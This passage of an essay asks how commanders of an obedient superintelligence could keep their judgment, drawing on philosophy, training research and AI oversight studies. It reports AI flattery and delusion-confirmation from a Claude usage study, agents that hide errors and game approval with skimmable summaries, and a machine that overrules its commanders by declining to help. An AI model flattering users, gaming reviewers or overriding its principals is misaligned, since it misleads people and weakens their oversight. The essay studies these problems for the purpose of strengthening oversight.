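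Commanders who weren't patient would have trouble finding out how good their judgment was. A plan they veto never happens, so nobody sees whether it would have worked. The superintelligence could make an estimate years later, and in this example it would truthfully tell the later commander that about 199 out of every 200 vetoes had been mistakes. But the competent commander would hear that about 50 out of every 51 had been mistakes, and might well give up too.

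## Whether commanders would still know what to want

If competence matters mostly for giving good orders, much depends on what commanders want. An obedient superintelligence can forecast the results of any plan, but it takes its aims from its commanders. People whose machines do everything will still want things, but their wants might become crude. They might stop noticing what a plan would destroy, or be unable to say how much of one good thing they would give up for another. Several philosophers have argued that people learn to make these judgments only through work and responsibility, and commanders would have little work and perhaps not much responsibility.

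### The lord who only enjoys

The best-known argument comes from G. W. F. Hegel's *The Phenomenology of Mind* (1807). Two people fight because each wants the other to recognise him as a free being. One of them, afraid of dying, gives in and becomes the bondsman of the other, the lord. The bondsman then works on things and the lord consumes the results.

In Hegel's account, the bondsman has to shape things that resist him. This takes time and means putting off his own desires, and afterwards he can see something of himself in the finished object. Hegel calls labour "desire restrained and checked" and thinks it gives the bondsman a mind of his own. The lord encounters only the finished product, and enjoying it leaves nothing lasting behind. But Hegel thinks work forms the bondsman only because he has also been terrified for his life, which shook everything he took for granted. Without that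 fear, he would have gained only cleverness and stubbornness.

Hegel's argument fits the delta fairly well. Someone who builds a dike learns that every extra metre uses up clay, money and part of somebody's field, so their wish for safety comes to include a sense of what must be given up for it. The founding commanders would have learned this in their earlier careers. Their successors would be lords from birth and, unlike Hegel's lord, would have risked nothing to gain that position.

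In *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015), Coeckelbergh applies Hegel's argument to automation. He constructs an argument that the real trouble is that people remain masters, and become "vulnerable, alienated, and automated" ones, rather than that robots will enslave them, as people have long feared. He uses a definition of work as mixing one's labour with nature, under which repairing a machine counts as work but supervising it doesn't. Commanders of a superintelligence wouldn't even do the repairs. Coeckelbergh then questions this argument, and objects to thinking about people and technology as masters and slaves at all.

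Much of Hegel's case against the lord doesn't carry over to commanders. His lord fails because he wants complete independence but relies on the bondsman, and wants recognition from an equal but gets it from a subordinate. *What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025) argues that a master who wants neither hasn't failed. Its example comes from Frantz Fanon, the psychiatrist and critic of colonialism, who describes a master who wants work from the slave and has no interest in recognition. Masters can also recognise one another. Commanders want work from their machine, such as a flood barrier, rather than its esteem, and each has forty-nine equals who can offer recognition.

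These objections don't refute Hegel's claim about work, and part of it seems right. People often find out what they want by learning what they would have to give up for it. Commanders may need to meet resistance to learn this, but it can come from other people as well as from a material like clay. A commander who proposes flooding the farmland, for example, meets it when she has to defend the idea to a furious colleague from the farming district.

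### Whether people care about what they don't do

John Stuart Mill argued in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861) that people with no part in public affairs stop caring about them. He was attacking the old saying that a good despot would provide the best government. Even if the despot provided good laws, fair courts and light taxes, Mill argued, hardly anybody would take the trouble to think when their thinking would have no effect. The public would understand politics about as well as people who have never handled a tool understand a trade. Their feelings would shrink too, because "the food of feeling is action".

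Mill's argument is about a despot's subjects, and he repeats another old saying, that a despotism has at most one patriot, the despot himself. To govern well, Mill's despot would have to follow every branch of the administration in every district, or find people who could, and Mill doubts that anyone would willingly take the job. Commanders give the orders, as the despot does, so the argument seems to spare them, but a superintelligence removes nearly all of the despot's labour. A commander who just reads a recommendation and approves it has the despot's title but about as much influence on the result as a subject, while one who argues about what the plan is for still has a reason to think. Mill's argument therefore predicts decay in passive commanders but not in active ones, and gives no way of telling which they would be. It gives more reason to worry about recruits, who would grow up among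 the subjects.

His evidence is also weak. He claims that a free people would decline within a few generations under a good despot, and supports this with a contemptuous generalisation about "Oriental" peoples and a remark that Augustus's mild rule prepared the Romans for Tiberius.

Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, makes a related claim about machines. Stuart Russell's account of enfeeblement stresses lost knowledge and autonomy, whereas Rousse thinks the greater danger is that people lose the capacity to care about anything. On this view caring is a set of skills that people have to keep practising. Rousse describes four:

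- Receptivity is openness to things that matter before one has worked out what use they are. A commander who came to inspect a dike might find the fishing villages unexpectedly moving.
- Articulation turns a vague sense that something is wrong into words that other people can respond to.
- Commitment under uncertainty means staking oneself on a project that might fail.
- Coordination is the business of making requests and promises and holding one another to them.

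A machine that resolves every ambiguity and always recommends the best option takes away the occasions for practising these skills.

Rousse holds that people produce their values by noticing things, arguing about them and making commitments, and that the values don't exist in their heads beforehand. If Rousse is right, commanders who leave all the work to a superintelligence might form fewer values in each generation. Even a machine that read their intent perfectly would then have to guess more in order to obey them.

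One example in Rousse's short, conceptual paper suggests a way out. The phrase "sexual harassment" helped women see more clearly what was happening to them at work and organise against it. Most of them got the phrase from someone else, and they presumably cared more afterwards. A superintelligence that found the right words for a commander's unease about the villages might have the same effect. Rousse warns that people who let AI draft their positions cut themselves off from the process that turns a concern into a commitment, but this seems truest of those who ask for a position before they have a concern. Rousse also points out that caring is morally neutral, since drug cartels care about their business. Commanders could therefore keep all four skills and still want something terrible.

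### Where moral skill comes from

Soldiers face a more concrete version of the problem, because they learn restraint through work that machines have begun to take over. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) follows Aristotle in holding that people acquire virtues by practice. A person becomes honest by telling the truth many times, at first with guidance, and gradually learns whom to tell, when, and how much. Someone who means well but lacks this skill will often misjudge these things. Vallor calls the loss of such skill "moral deskilling". She fears that soldiers who leave the fighting to autonomous weapons won't learn to use force ethically, even if they supervise the weapons.

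*Tools of war and virtue* (Hovd, 2023) quotes a 2015 version of the argument, in which Vallor adds that a supervisor needs more experience and practical wisdom than the subordinate. Taken literally, this would disqualify every possible commander of a superintelligence, however well trained. That seems too strong, since a homeowner can properly tell a wiser architect what the house is for. Vallor also says that neither a classroom nor a simulator can teach military virtue, because failure in a real war has lifelong moral consequences and failure in a simulator does not. This claim is more worrying, because a superintelligence would be especially good at providing lessons and simulations.

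Hovd answers that people bring their character to war from elsewhere. In 1968 Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, came upon US soldiers murdering villagers at My Lai and landed between the troops and the fleeing villagers. Vallor treats this as a model of military virtue. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing, which included the Boy Scouts, an active church life, and a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around them. Hovd also argues that if only war could teach people to judge war, Congress would have no business overseeing the army.

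One life story can't show what made Thompson brave, and quite possibly some of the men who did the shooting had been scouts too. The point about Congress is stronger, because if civilians can judge a war, commanders could learn fairness and restraint from friends, children and committee quarrels, and then apply them to decisions about dikes. But a superintelligence that does all the work may also look after the children, nurse the sick and settle the quarrels, which would leave people less everyday practice to draw on. Vallor herself says that whether a technology deskills people is an empirical question and depends on how they use it.

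### What people already ask AI to decide

Some evidence comes from people who use today's AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week in December 2025. (Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic.) They looked for conversations that might distort a user's picture of reality, and for those where the user left a moral judgement or a personal decision to Claude.

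The classifiers found severe potential to distort reality, as when Claude confirmed a delusion, in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe handovers of moral judgements and of decisions were each less common, but still occurred more than once in 10,000 conversations. With moderate cases included, the overall rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and below 1 per cent in software development. This difference seems worrying for commanders, who would give up the technical work and keep the decisions about values, but it comes partly from the definitions. Sharma and colleagues count the handover of a decision only if it involves the user's values, and fixing a bug seldom does.

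How people handed over moral judgements is more informative than how often they did. They nearly always asked for the verdict themselves, with questions such as "am I wrong?", and rarely argued with the answer. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In the December sample, the researchers found nobody who had visibly adopted a moral judgement at odds with their own values. They don't find this reassuring, because they could detect such a change only if the user noticed it and told Claude in the same conversation. A commander might also fail to notice that their values had drifted.

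Flattery was the most common way Claude risked distorting a user's picture of the world, well ahead of inventing facts. Users seemed to like conversations that carried this kind of risk. In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion or handover received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. Users were less pleased when they showed signs of having made a judgement or taken an action that wasn't really their own, probably because many regretted it.

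These ratings can't show that flattery made anyone's judgement worse, because each covers a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a blunter reply. Sharma and colleagues also ran a small experiment with 360 artificial prompts that invited Claude to take over a judgement or confirm a dubious belief. They used a preference model, which scores answers during training, to pick the best of up to 32 replies. The share of replies that went along with the user hardly changed. Training of this kind may therefore do little to discourage such replies, though it didn't encourage them much in this test.

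An obedient superintelligence wouldn't confirm a commander's delusion, but it could still flatter to some extent by dwelling on true compliments. Commanders who enjoyed this could make it a standing order. Some Claude users already require it to call them "Master", which Sharma and colleagues think might inflate their sense of authority.

### More time for moral questions

Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as a loss of power only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to sense what they value, or to act on what they value. In their view, someone who has GPS is no worse off for forgetting how to navigate by the stars. By this standard, commanders could safely forget how to design a dike, but they would still need to be able to recognise that a village is worth keeping.

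Aristotle argued that a householder judges a house better than its builder does. This offers some reassurance that commanders could still judge a superintelligence's work without knowing how to do it themselves. But a householder lives in the house, while a commander may not live with the results of the work they order.

A more ambitious reply is that commanders would become better at choosing ends because they could spend all their time on it. Wood and Rebera (2026) provide some support in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, which is mainly about soldiers using AI whose workings nobody can follow. They argue that soldiers can use such AI responsibly if they have good character, well-developed judgement and the minimum necessary technical knowledge, and that training should therefore cultivate humane qualities that cannot be quantified. They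 also suggest treating judgement as a finite resource. If it is, a commander who no longer uses it on concrete and budgets has more left for choosing ends.

Wood and Rebera believe that machines can't supply this kind of judgement because nobody can reduce it to rules, and that if anyone could, someone would probably have programmed it already. This is a poor argument, since by their own account modern AI learns patterns that nobody wrote down. A superintelligence might well understand moral questions better than its commanders do. Even if it does, commanders can get better at moral judgement by using their free time to practise.

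The history of earlier tools is fairly encouraging. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (*AI as Part of Self*, 2026) point out that aids such as writing often led people to reorganise their mental work and specialise, without any general decline. They think the danger comes from delegating without a plan, letting machines take over evaluation as well as calculation while people develop no new role. Vallor (*AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, 2017) doubts that automation will keep creating richer opportunities for human skill, and expects machine expertise to become a tempting substitute for human wisdom too.

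Defenders of aristocracy long made a similar case for leisure. Aristotle wanted to deny craftsmen and farmers citizenship in his best city because he thought virtue and politics required free time. In 1791 Edmund Burke, the politician and critic of the French Revolution, listed leisure to read, reflect and converse among the things that form a natural ruling class. But he also listed learning to command and obey in an army, and learning vigilance where the slightest mistake can be ruinous. Leisured landowners still had to worry about wars, debts and bad harvests, whereas a superintelligence would give commanders leisure and remove most of these worries.

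### Six hundred families

Suppose 3,000 families farm the land that the delta plan would flood, so the fifth who would refuse any compensation come to 600. If the land stays dry, there is a 5 per cent chance that a flood will kill 2,000 people in the port within the century. Flooding the land reduces this to 1 per cent. On these invented figures, the plan saves 0.04 × 2,000 = 80 lives on average and forces 600 families from their homes. Let w be how bad one forced removal is compared with one death. Leaving everything else aside, the plan is worth it when

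80 > 600w

which means that w must be below about 0.13. In other words, the commanders should flood the land if they think one death is worse than seven and a half forced removals.

The superintelligence can supply every number here except w. A commander who has never owned anything irreplaceable might put w at zero, reasoning that the superintelligence can build each family a better farm further inland. For this plan, that commander may reach the same decision as a more sensitive one. But with w at zero, the commander would also remove 600 families to save a thousandth of a life, and over hundreds of plans such orders would do great harm. If medicine had also made early death rare, the commander might have little feeling for the loss of either a farm or a life.

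Explanation could help a lot. The superintelligence could introduce the commander to the farmers, or describe what became of people who lost their villages to earlier dams. Novels make readers care about losses they have never suffered, so a commander with an easy life need not be indifferent to them. Commanders would also have some losses of their own, since people can fall out with a friend or be passed over for committee chair even amid abundance. Suffering also doesn't reliably make people wise. Courts often excuse potential jurors who have been victims of a similar crime, because the experience may distort their judgement.

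The commander could also ask what value of w they would choose if they knew what such a loss was like. The answer might depend on the loss. After a year among the farmers, they would set w at 0.3 and leave the land dry, but after a year among families whose children drowned in the port's last flood, they would set it at 0.05 and flood the land. Both forecasts could be correct, and the commander would still have to decide which year's experience should count for more, which another forecast wouldn't settle.

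## Ways to keep commanders competent

A commander who spends a year among farmers before deciding what happens to their land is already getting a kind of training. Airlines, craftsmen and governments have tried many other ways to keep people good at work they seldom do, or to teach them work they would otherwise never learn. Most of these methods would be cheap for a body of fifty commanders, and some have decent evidence behind them. It is less clear who would make the commanders keep using them.

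### Practice on a schedule

The usual way to counter skill decay is practice. Once or twice a year, airline pilots practise emergencies in a simulator that most of them will never face on a real flight, such as an engine failure at take-off. An examiner watches, and pilots who fail can't carry passengers until they have retrained and passed. This takes each pilot a few days a year, and the airline needs a simulator that costs millions.

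Drills mostly preserve the specific skills people practise in them. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies from the standard syllabus, sometimes in the familiar form and sometimes by surprise. The pilots handled the familiar versions well, but when the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely between pilots. Their training had given them little practice in recognising when to use the responses they had learned.

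Recognising a problem is most of a commander's job, so commanders would learn little from an exercise in which they were told to find a forgotten spending cap. Old decisions with known results would make better exercises. The superintelligence could give the commanders everything a government knew before it built a dam in the 1960s, let them decide, and then tell them what happened. In an afternoon they would learn how the decision turned out over thirty years, which they can't do with their own dikes.

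There is some evidence that people can train this kind of judgment. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) studied volunteers who forecast world events in a tournament funded by the US government. Less than an hour of training in probability made them 6 to 11 per cent more accurate over the following year. But those questions had clear answers within months, and nobody knows whether the benefit carries over to decisions about the next century.

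Practice can also pass a craft from one generation to the next. At Ise in Japan, carpenters have rebuilt the main shrine buildings about every twenty years since 690, on a plot next to the old ones. At that interval, a carpenter can help as a learner in his twenties, do the skilled work in his forties and advise in his sixties, so there are always living carpenters with the tacit knowledge. The last rebuilding, in 2013, cost more than 50 billion yen, or around half a billion dollars.

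People rebuild the shrine at Ise for religious reasons, which may be why they have funded the work for so long. Even so, civil wars stopped the rebuilding for more than a century, starting in the 1400s. Carpenters were later able to resume it, presumably because their trade had continued at other shrines and temples, though historians think the design changed.

Every twenty years, the interval at which Japan's Ise Shrine is rebuilt, commanders in their thirties, fifties and seventies could together decide afresh how to protect the delta. They would make their own visits and rough calculations before looking at the superintelligence's plan. But they would have no model of a good decision to check theirs against, whereas a carpenter at Ise can compare a new beam with the old one next door.

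### Giving some of the work back

Commanders can develop competence through real work as well as exercises. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) describe how a system might divide tasks between people and AI agents. They worry that people who stop doing routine work will lose the ability to judge it as well as to do it. They suggest that the system should "perhaps" accept some inefficiency and occasionally give people tasks it would otherwise give to a machine. It could also make experts write down their reasons, or list the ways a plan might fail before they approve it.

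Their proposal for beginners is more detailed. Junior staff have traditionally learned from small, repetitive jobs, which AI takes over first. Tomašev and colleagues don't think watching the AI work is enough for juniors. They want software that tracks what each junior can do and assigns tasks slightly beyond it. The AI would do part of the task or supply a template at first, and withdraw this help as the junior improved.

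Nobody has tested the scheme, but the experiments on programming and the Californian road projects suggest which tasks to hand back. A future commander would learn more about judging orders by working out what villagers want from their drainage, choosing how much flooding to accept, and answering to the residents when the next wet winter comes. Pouring the concrete would teach them little about it. They would see the results of their decisions within a year or two, and the superintelligence could catch any mistake that might drown someone.

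The villagers would still get worse drainage than they could have had, so that commanders could learn. Teaching hospitals make the same trade when they let trainee surgeons operate. The trade seems acceptable on small projects if the residents agree and the body compensates them, but it would be hard to defend for a sea wall. So commanders could practise on small decisions with quick results, where their competence would probably hold up anyway, but would get little real practice on the decisions that matter most.

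### Help for people who approve plans

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing an AI agent makes people worse at overseeing it. The agent works through steps faster than anyone can review them and keeps asking for permission to continue. The person gets tired, approves more quickly and loses track of what the agent is doing. Over time, the person also loses the skill needed to notice a bad step. If developers then treat each approval as a sign of good work and train the agent on it, the agent learns to write confident summaries that are easy to skim.

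The claim goes somewhat beyond its evidence. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who used AI to do their own work, and some of the rest is programmers complaining that reviewing is boring. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page to read, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt.

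Their argument also assumes agents that make mistakes and sometimes hide them, while an obedient superintelligence does neither. In response to the suggestion that better AI will make oversight unnecessary, they argue in part that failures are chances to learn. Commanders lose those chances if the machine never fails.

Their proposals fall into six groups, most of which would work for commanders with small changes:

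| Kind of measure | Example from the paper | A version for commanders |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Record a view before seeing the AI's | Write down what the plan should protect before reading it |
| Design of decisions | Ask for approval only where it takes human judgment | Review the irreversible plans and let the timetables through |
| Monitoring | Plant known errors | Mix flawed plans in with the real ones |
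| Training | Do the task regularly without AI | Draw up one small plan a year unaided |
| Scheduling | Breaks and rotation | Move between flood defence, schools and finance |
| Design of roles | Keep people who gain from approval out of the review | Exclude the port's commander from the vote on the port's barrier |

Planted errors are the most interesting of these methods because they would give commanders feedback they don't otherwise get. Airports already do this with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of ordinary luggage. Suppose the commanders see a thousand plans a year, of which one is really bad, and the superintelligence adds twenty with deliberate flaws, revealing each one straight after the vote. A commander who catches ten of the twenty has a true catch rate of roughly 30 to 70 per cent. If the commander keeps catching half, the range narrows to about 40 to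 60 per cent after five years and a hundred planted plans, which would take a century with real bad plans alone.

A truthful superintelligence could plant flaws in its plans to test commanders only if they had agreed to the exercise beforehand. The tests might also make commanders too suspicious and lead them to veto good plans, which is a serious mistake when nearly all plans are good. The method works better for facts than for value judgments. The superintelligence can leave out the fact that a delta is sinking and see who asks about it, but it can't easily plant an error about how much a village is worth, since there is no agreed answer.

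Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to score well on the measure without reviewing any better. There is also early evidence that people dislike systems that stop them relying too much on AI. An employer can make office workers use such a system, but commanders could switch it off.

### The machine as a teacher

An obedient superintelligence would presumably be the best teacher anyone has ever had, so non-formation, where commanders never become competent in the first place, looks easy to prevent. Three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026 give some idea of how much a good one helps.

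Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, their teachers either built half their mathematics lessons around Google's chatbot or taught as usual. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers 18 middle schools in Tennessee, where struggling pupils used practice software with an AI tutor called Khanmigo over two school years. Liu, Sweet and colleagues studied 2,379 students at the University of Maryland in autumn 2025 for *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*. Half of the 30 instructors, chosen at random, added an AI assistant to their courses.

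| Trial | How students came to use the tutor | How much they used it | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | Teachers planned lessons around it | 69% reached 12 hours | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
| Tennessee | It was one click away during compulsory practice | Typical pupil messaged it on a third of practice days | +0.06 to +0.08 a year in mathematics |
| Maryland | It was on the course website if they wanted it | About 15% ever tried it | −0.37 in final grades |

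These figures measure the effect of offering a tutor, which can be very different from the effect of using one. If a tutor changes results only for the people who use it, then

effect of offering = share who use it × average effect on a user

so an excellent tutor that one student in twenty opens will hardly move the average. Education researchers have a name for this, the "five-percent problem", which Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, explains as the rough share of pupils who use learning software as its makers intend.

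Teachers in Sierra Leone solved this problem by introducing each topic, having pupils work in pairs with the chatbot, and then leading a discussion. Pupils were mainly trying to get an answer in only 5 per cent of the conversations. Each extra hour with the chatbot raised test scores by about 0.016 of a standard deviation. Classes averaged 15 hours, which implies a gain of 0.24, close to the measured effect. That effect is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.49. Google was also testing its own product, although an outside firm wrote and ran the tests.

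The Tennessee pupils had compulsory sessions with a teacher in the room and an on-screen AI tutor that coached them without giving answers. Nearly all of them tried the tutor, but the typical pupil sent it a message in only 17 per cent of the sessions in which they got something wrong, and about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The gains were about what earlier research would predict for the same software without AI. Oreopoulos and Low conclude that the gains were limited by how much pupils engaged with the tutor rather than by their access to it.

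The Maryland result is the strangest. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that students used the assistant too little for it to have plausibly done so much harm. If the whole loss fell on the 15 per cent who tried it, each would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations (0.37 / 0.15), enough to take an average student to the bottom 1 per cent. With 15 instructors on each side, differences in how they grade may explain much of the loss.

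Students in the Maryland courses with the assistant also took part much less in online discussions, quizzes and assignments, by 0.90 of a standard deviation. Liu, Sweet and colleagues suspect that the assistant replaced activities that students would have learned from, but the same doubt applies. The assistant did little tutoring in any case. Only two instructors ended the term with it set to guide students towards answers, and fewer than 1 per cent of requests were for comments on the student's own work.

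A later trial suggests that instructors can make a large difference. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked instructors to invent their own uses for AI and gave them technical help. Some built role-plays in which students had to get information out of an imaginary company, and others built coaches that answered questions with questions. Scores on supervised exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations. The results don't show which designs worked.

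A more capable AI would not necessarily help with any of this. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on material from the GRE, an entrance exam for graduate schools. It counted differences of up to 0.25 of a standard deviation as equivalent, a margin about as large as the entire effect in Sierra Leone. Yet in the two trials behind *Access is Not Enough* (2026), nearly half of the children asked to use an AI reading tutor on their own never opened it, even though they had time set aside for it. Having an adult sit with the children and encourage them raised use by one to four minutes a week.

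Commanders may be more willing to learn than bored twelve-year-olds, and a superintelligence could make even the history of river deltas gripping. Oreopoulos and Low allow that a tutor that took more initiative might have engaged their pupils. But in Sierra Leone, teachers decided that lessons would happen, and pupils who started with stronger mathematics gained most. A poorly educated commander would lack that head start and would have nobody to insist on lessons.

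### Choosing and testing commanders

Training can't fully make up for a lack of aptitude or interest. A test before entry can screen out people who lack them, and even an easy exam would have excluded Carlos II of Spain. Testing also counters the tendency of a body that picks its own members to fill up with relatives and friends.

The most famous example is China, which chose many of its officials by written examination for most of the period from about 600 to 1905. Thousands of candidates competed for each handful of degrees. The winners were certainly clever and hard-working, but it is difficult to say how much better they governed, because no one can observe how China would have been governed without examinations.

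The United States offers a better comparison, because in 1883 it began to require exams for some government jobs and not others. Moreira and Pérez, in *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*, found that customs offices subject to the reform hired people with better professional backgrounds and kept them longer, but the offices didn't collect revenue any more cheaply. Politicians who could no longer give the tested jobs to their friends created more of the untested ones. Aneja and Xu, in *Strengthening State Capacity*, found that post offices made fewer delivery errors after the same reform. But protecting postal workers from being fired after elections may have mattered as much as the exam, and neither study is about people who set policy.

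Rome relied on experience. According to the historian Polybius, nobody could stand for political office before serving in ten military campaigns. Later laws required politicians to hold offices in a set order, with a minimum age for each, so a consul had normally spent a year in charge of public money and another as a judge or governor. This surely taught Roman politicians a good deal, but it was worse at weeding out the bad ones. Nathan Rosenstein found in *Imperatores Victi* (1990) that generals who lost battles won later offices about as often as those who didn't.

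A governing body could require candidates to pass an open exam and then run a district for five years. During that time, the superintelligence would be under orders to answer their questions but propose nothing. The residents could then say how they had fared, which is the kind of judgment Aristotle trusted the users of a thing to make. The districts would lose the benefit of the superintelligence's proposals, and the candidates would give up several years.

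### Rules that demand competence

A law can also require the people in charge of AI to be competent. Under the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use AI systems for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing must give oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The systems must allow those people to understand the machine's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, and override or stop it.

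The rule is meant to prevent rubber-stamping and dependence on advice that nobody checks. There is no evidence yet on whether it works. Its requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery.

Critics doubt that such rules can work. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't perform the oversight assigned to them, so the requirement makes a bad system look safe. Mitchell and colleagues add that these frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could do it at every decision. The Act doesn't set an exam, so an organisation largely decides for itself what competence is necessary.

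A vague duty can still be useful if an outside authority enforces it, as Britain's nuclear inspectors do with the intelligent customer rule. But the commanders of an obedient superintelligence would write the law, apply it to themselves and appoint the inspectors, so no outside authority would enforce the duty.

### A machine that declines to help

In Stuart Russell's shoelace example, from the 80,000 Hours interview, the safeguard is built into the machine, which sometimes declines to help. This would counter both the loss of existing skills and the failure to develop them in the first place, without anyone having to remember to schedule training.

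But Russell's machine starts out uncertain about what people want and learns it mainly from their behavior. A commander who skips every lesson gives it evidence that commanders don't want lessons. To keep refusing, it would have to conclude, as parents often do about a child, that the skipping is a weakness and that the commander really wants to stay capable. If it acted on that conclusion, it would be overruling its commanders and would no longer be an obedient superintelligence.

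The two ideas are compatible if the commanders order the refusal themselves. A commander might say, "Don't show me your recommendation until I have written mine." People do something similar when they ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. This becomes difficult if the commander is tired the next evening and says, "Just tell me." The machine could remind the commander of the earlier order and ask which one to follow, and it could wait until morning if the commander had told it to, but otherwise it has to obey.

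It is also unclear how much refusing helps. The Turkish students whose version of GPT-4 gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm that the ordinary version caused. But *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) found that, among 334 university students preparing for an exam that paid for good results, those who could use an AI tutor freely did better than those who first had to read on their own. Perhaps people with a reason to learn don't need an AI to withhold help, but commanders with such a reason would be in little danger of losing their competence anyway.

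### Who makes the commanders train

Every remedy here needs the commanders' consent, and they can withdraw it. They have some reason to. Suppose training one generation costs it c in time and effort and brings benefits worth B in total, of which a share s arrives during its own time in office. The generation gains by training only if

sB > c

while everyone affected, taken together, gains whenever B > c. For plans that last a century, a commander with twenty years left might see a fifth of the benefit. If so, that commander would be better off skipping training worth four times what it costs. Commanders who care about their successors will count more of B as their own, and many people do care. But each generation can also tell itself that the next one will catch up, since the superintelligence will always be there to teach it.

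The same problem arises within a generation. If fifty commanders vote and a plan needs 26 votes to pass, one commander's vote changes the result only when exactly 25 of the others are in favour. Even if each of the others voted by tossing a coin, that would happen only about one time in nine. A commander's year of hard study will therefore usually make no difference to what the group does.

The founders understand the danger and still have the skills, so they could try to settle the matter in advance by ordering the superintelligence never to obey anyone who hasn't passed the course, whatever later commanders say. A superintelligence could enforce that order for a thousand years. Human institutions can't make commitments this strong. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) estimates that half of all national constitutions last less than 19 years.

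But the founders may choose a bad course, or one that stops being suitable as the world changes, and nobody could correct them. The machine would be obeying dead commanders over living ones, like the autopilot in *WALL-E*. If the course became useless, commanders would have to keep taking it forever, unless the machine could decide that it was useless, in which case the machine would be making policy.

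A weaker commitment seems better. The founders could let any generation abolish the training, but only for people who take office after its own members have left. The US constitution has a similar rule for congressional pay, where a rise can't take effect until after the next election. Members then couldn't exempt themselves from the training. They could still exempt their successors, and a determined body could first repeal the restriction and then exempt itself. A compulsory ten-year delay on both abolishing the training and repealing the restriction would at least give people time to object.

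Outside examiners would deal with the conflict of interest more directly. Venice had similar officials from the thirteenth century. When a doge (the city's elected head of state) died, one group revised the oath that would bind his successor, and another investigated his conduct and could make his heirs pay. This timing helped because no doge was in office to resist. But the officials came from a few hundred noble families that already held most of the power. The members of a body that commands a superintelligence would have no such equals outside it, and they could dismiss any examiner who judged them incompetent.

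The founders could tell the machine to accept no new commander without the examiners' consent. This would give the examiners some command over the machine, so they, like the commanders, would be tempted to pick their friends and would need someone to test them. They would also come from a public that had never built a dike or balanced a budget.

After a few generations, the people who set the test may not know what belongs in it. This happened in China, where from the fourteenth century civil service candidates had to follow one philosopher's commentaries on the Confucian classics, and the examiners had all passed by mastering them. The exams long included questions on legal judgments, but the government dropped these in the 1750s (Benjamin Elman, *A Cultural History of Civil Examinations in Late Imperial China*, 2000). Many successful candidates went on to run a county, where hearing lawsuits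 was a large part of the job.

A superintelligence could help more with testing commanders than with any other measure on this list. The founders could order it to give their own exam to each new generation of commanders and publish a report on the results every ten years. The commanders and everyone they govern would then learn what skills the commanders had lost, without having to ask. Nobody would have to act on the report, and it would cost almost nothing. Later commanders could cancel the order, but the superintelligence would first tell them what they were giving up. Some might cancel it anyway, and others might stop reading the reports after ten alarming ones and no obvious harm.
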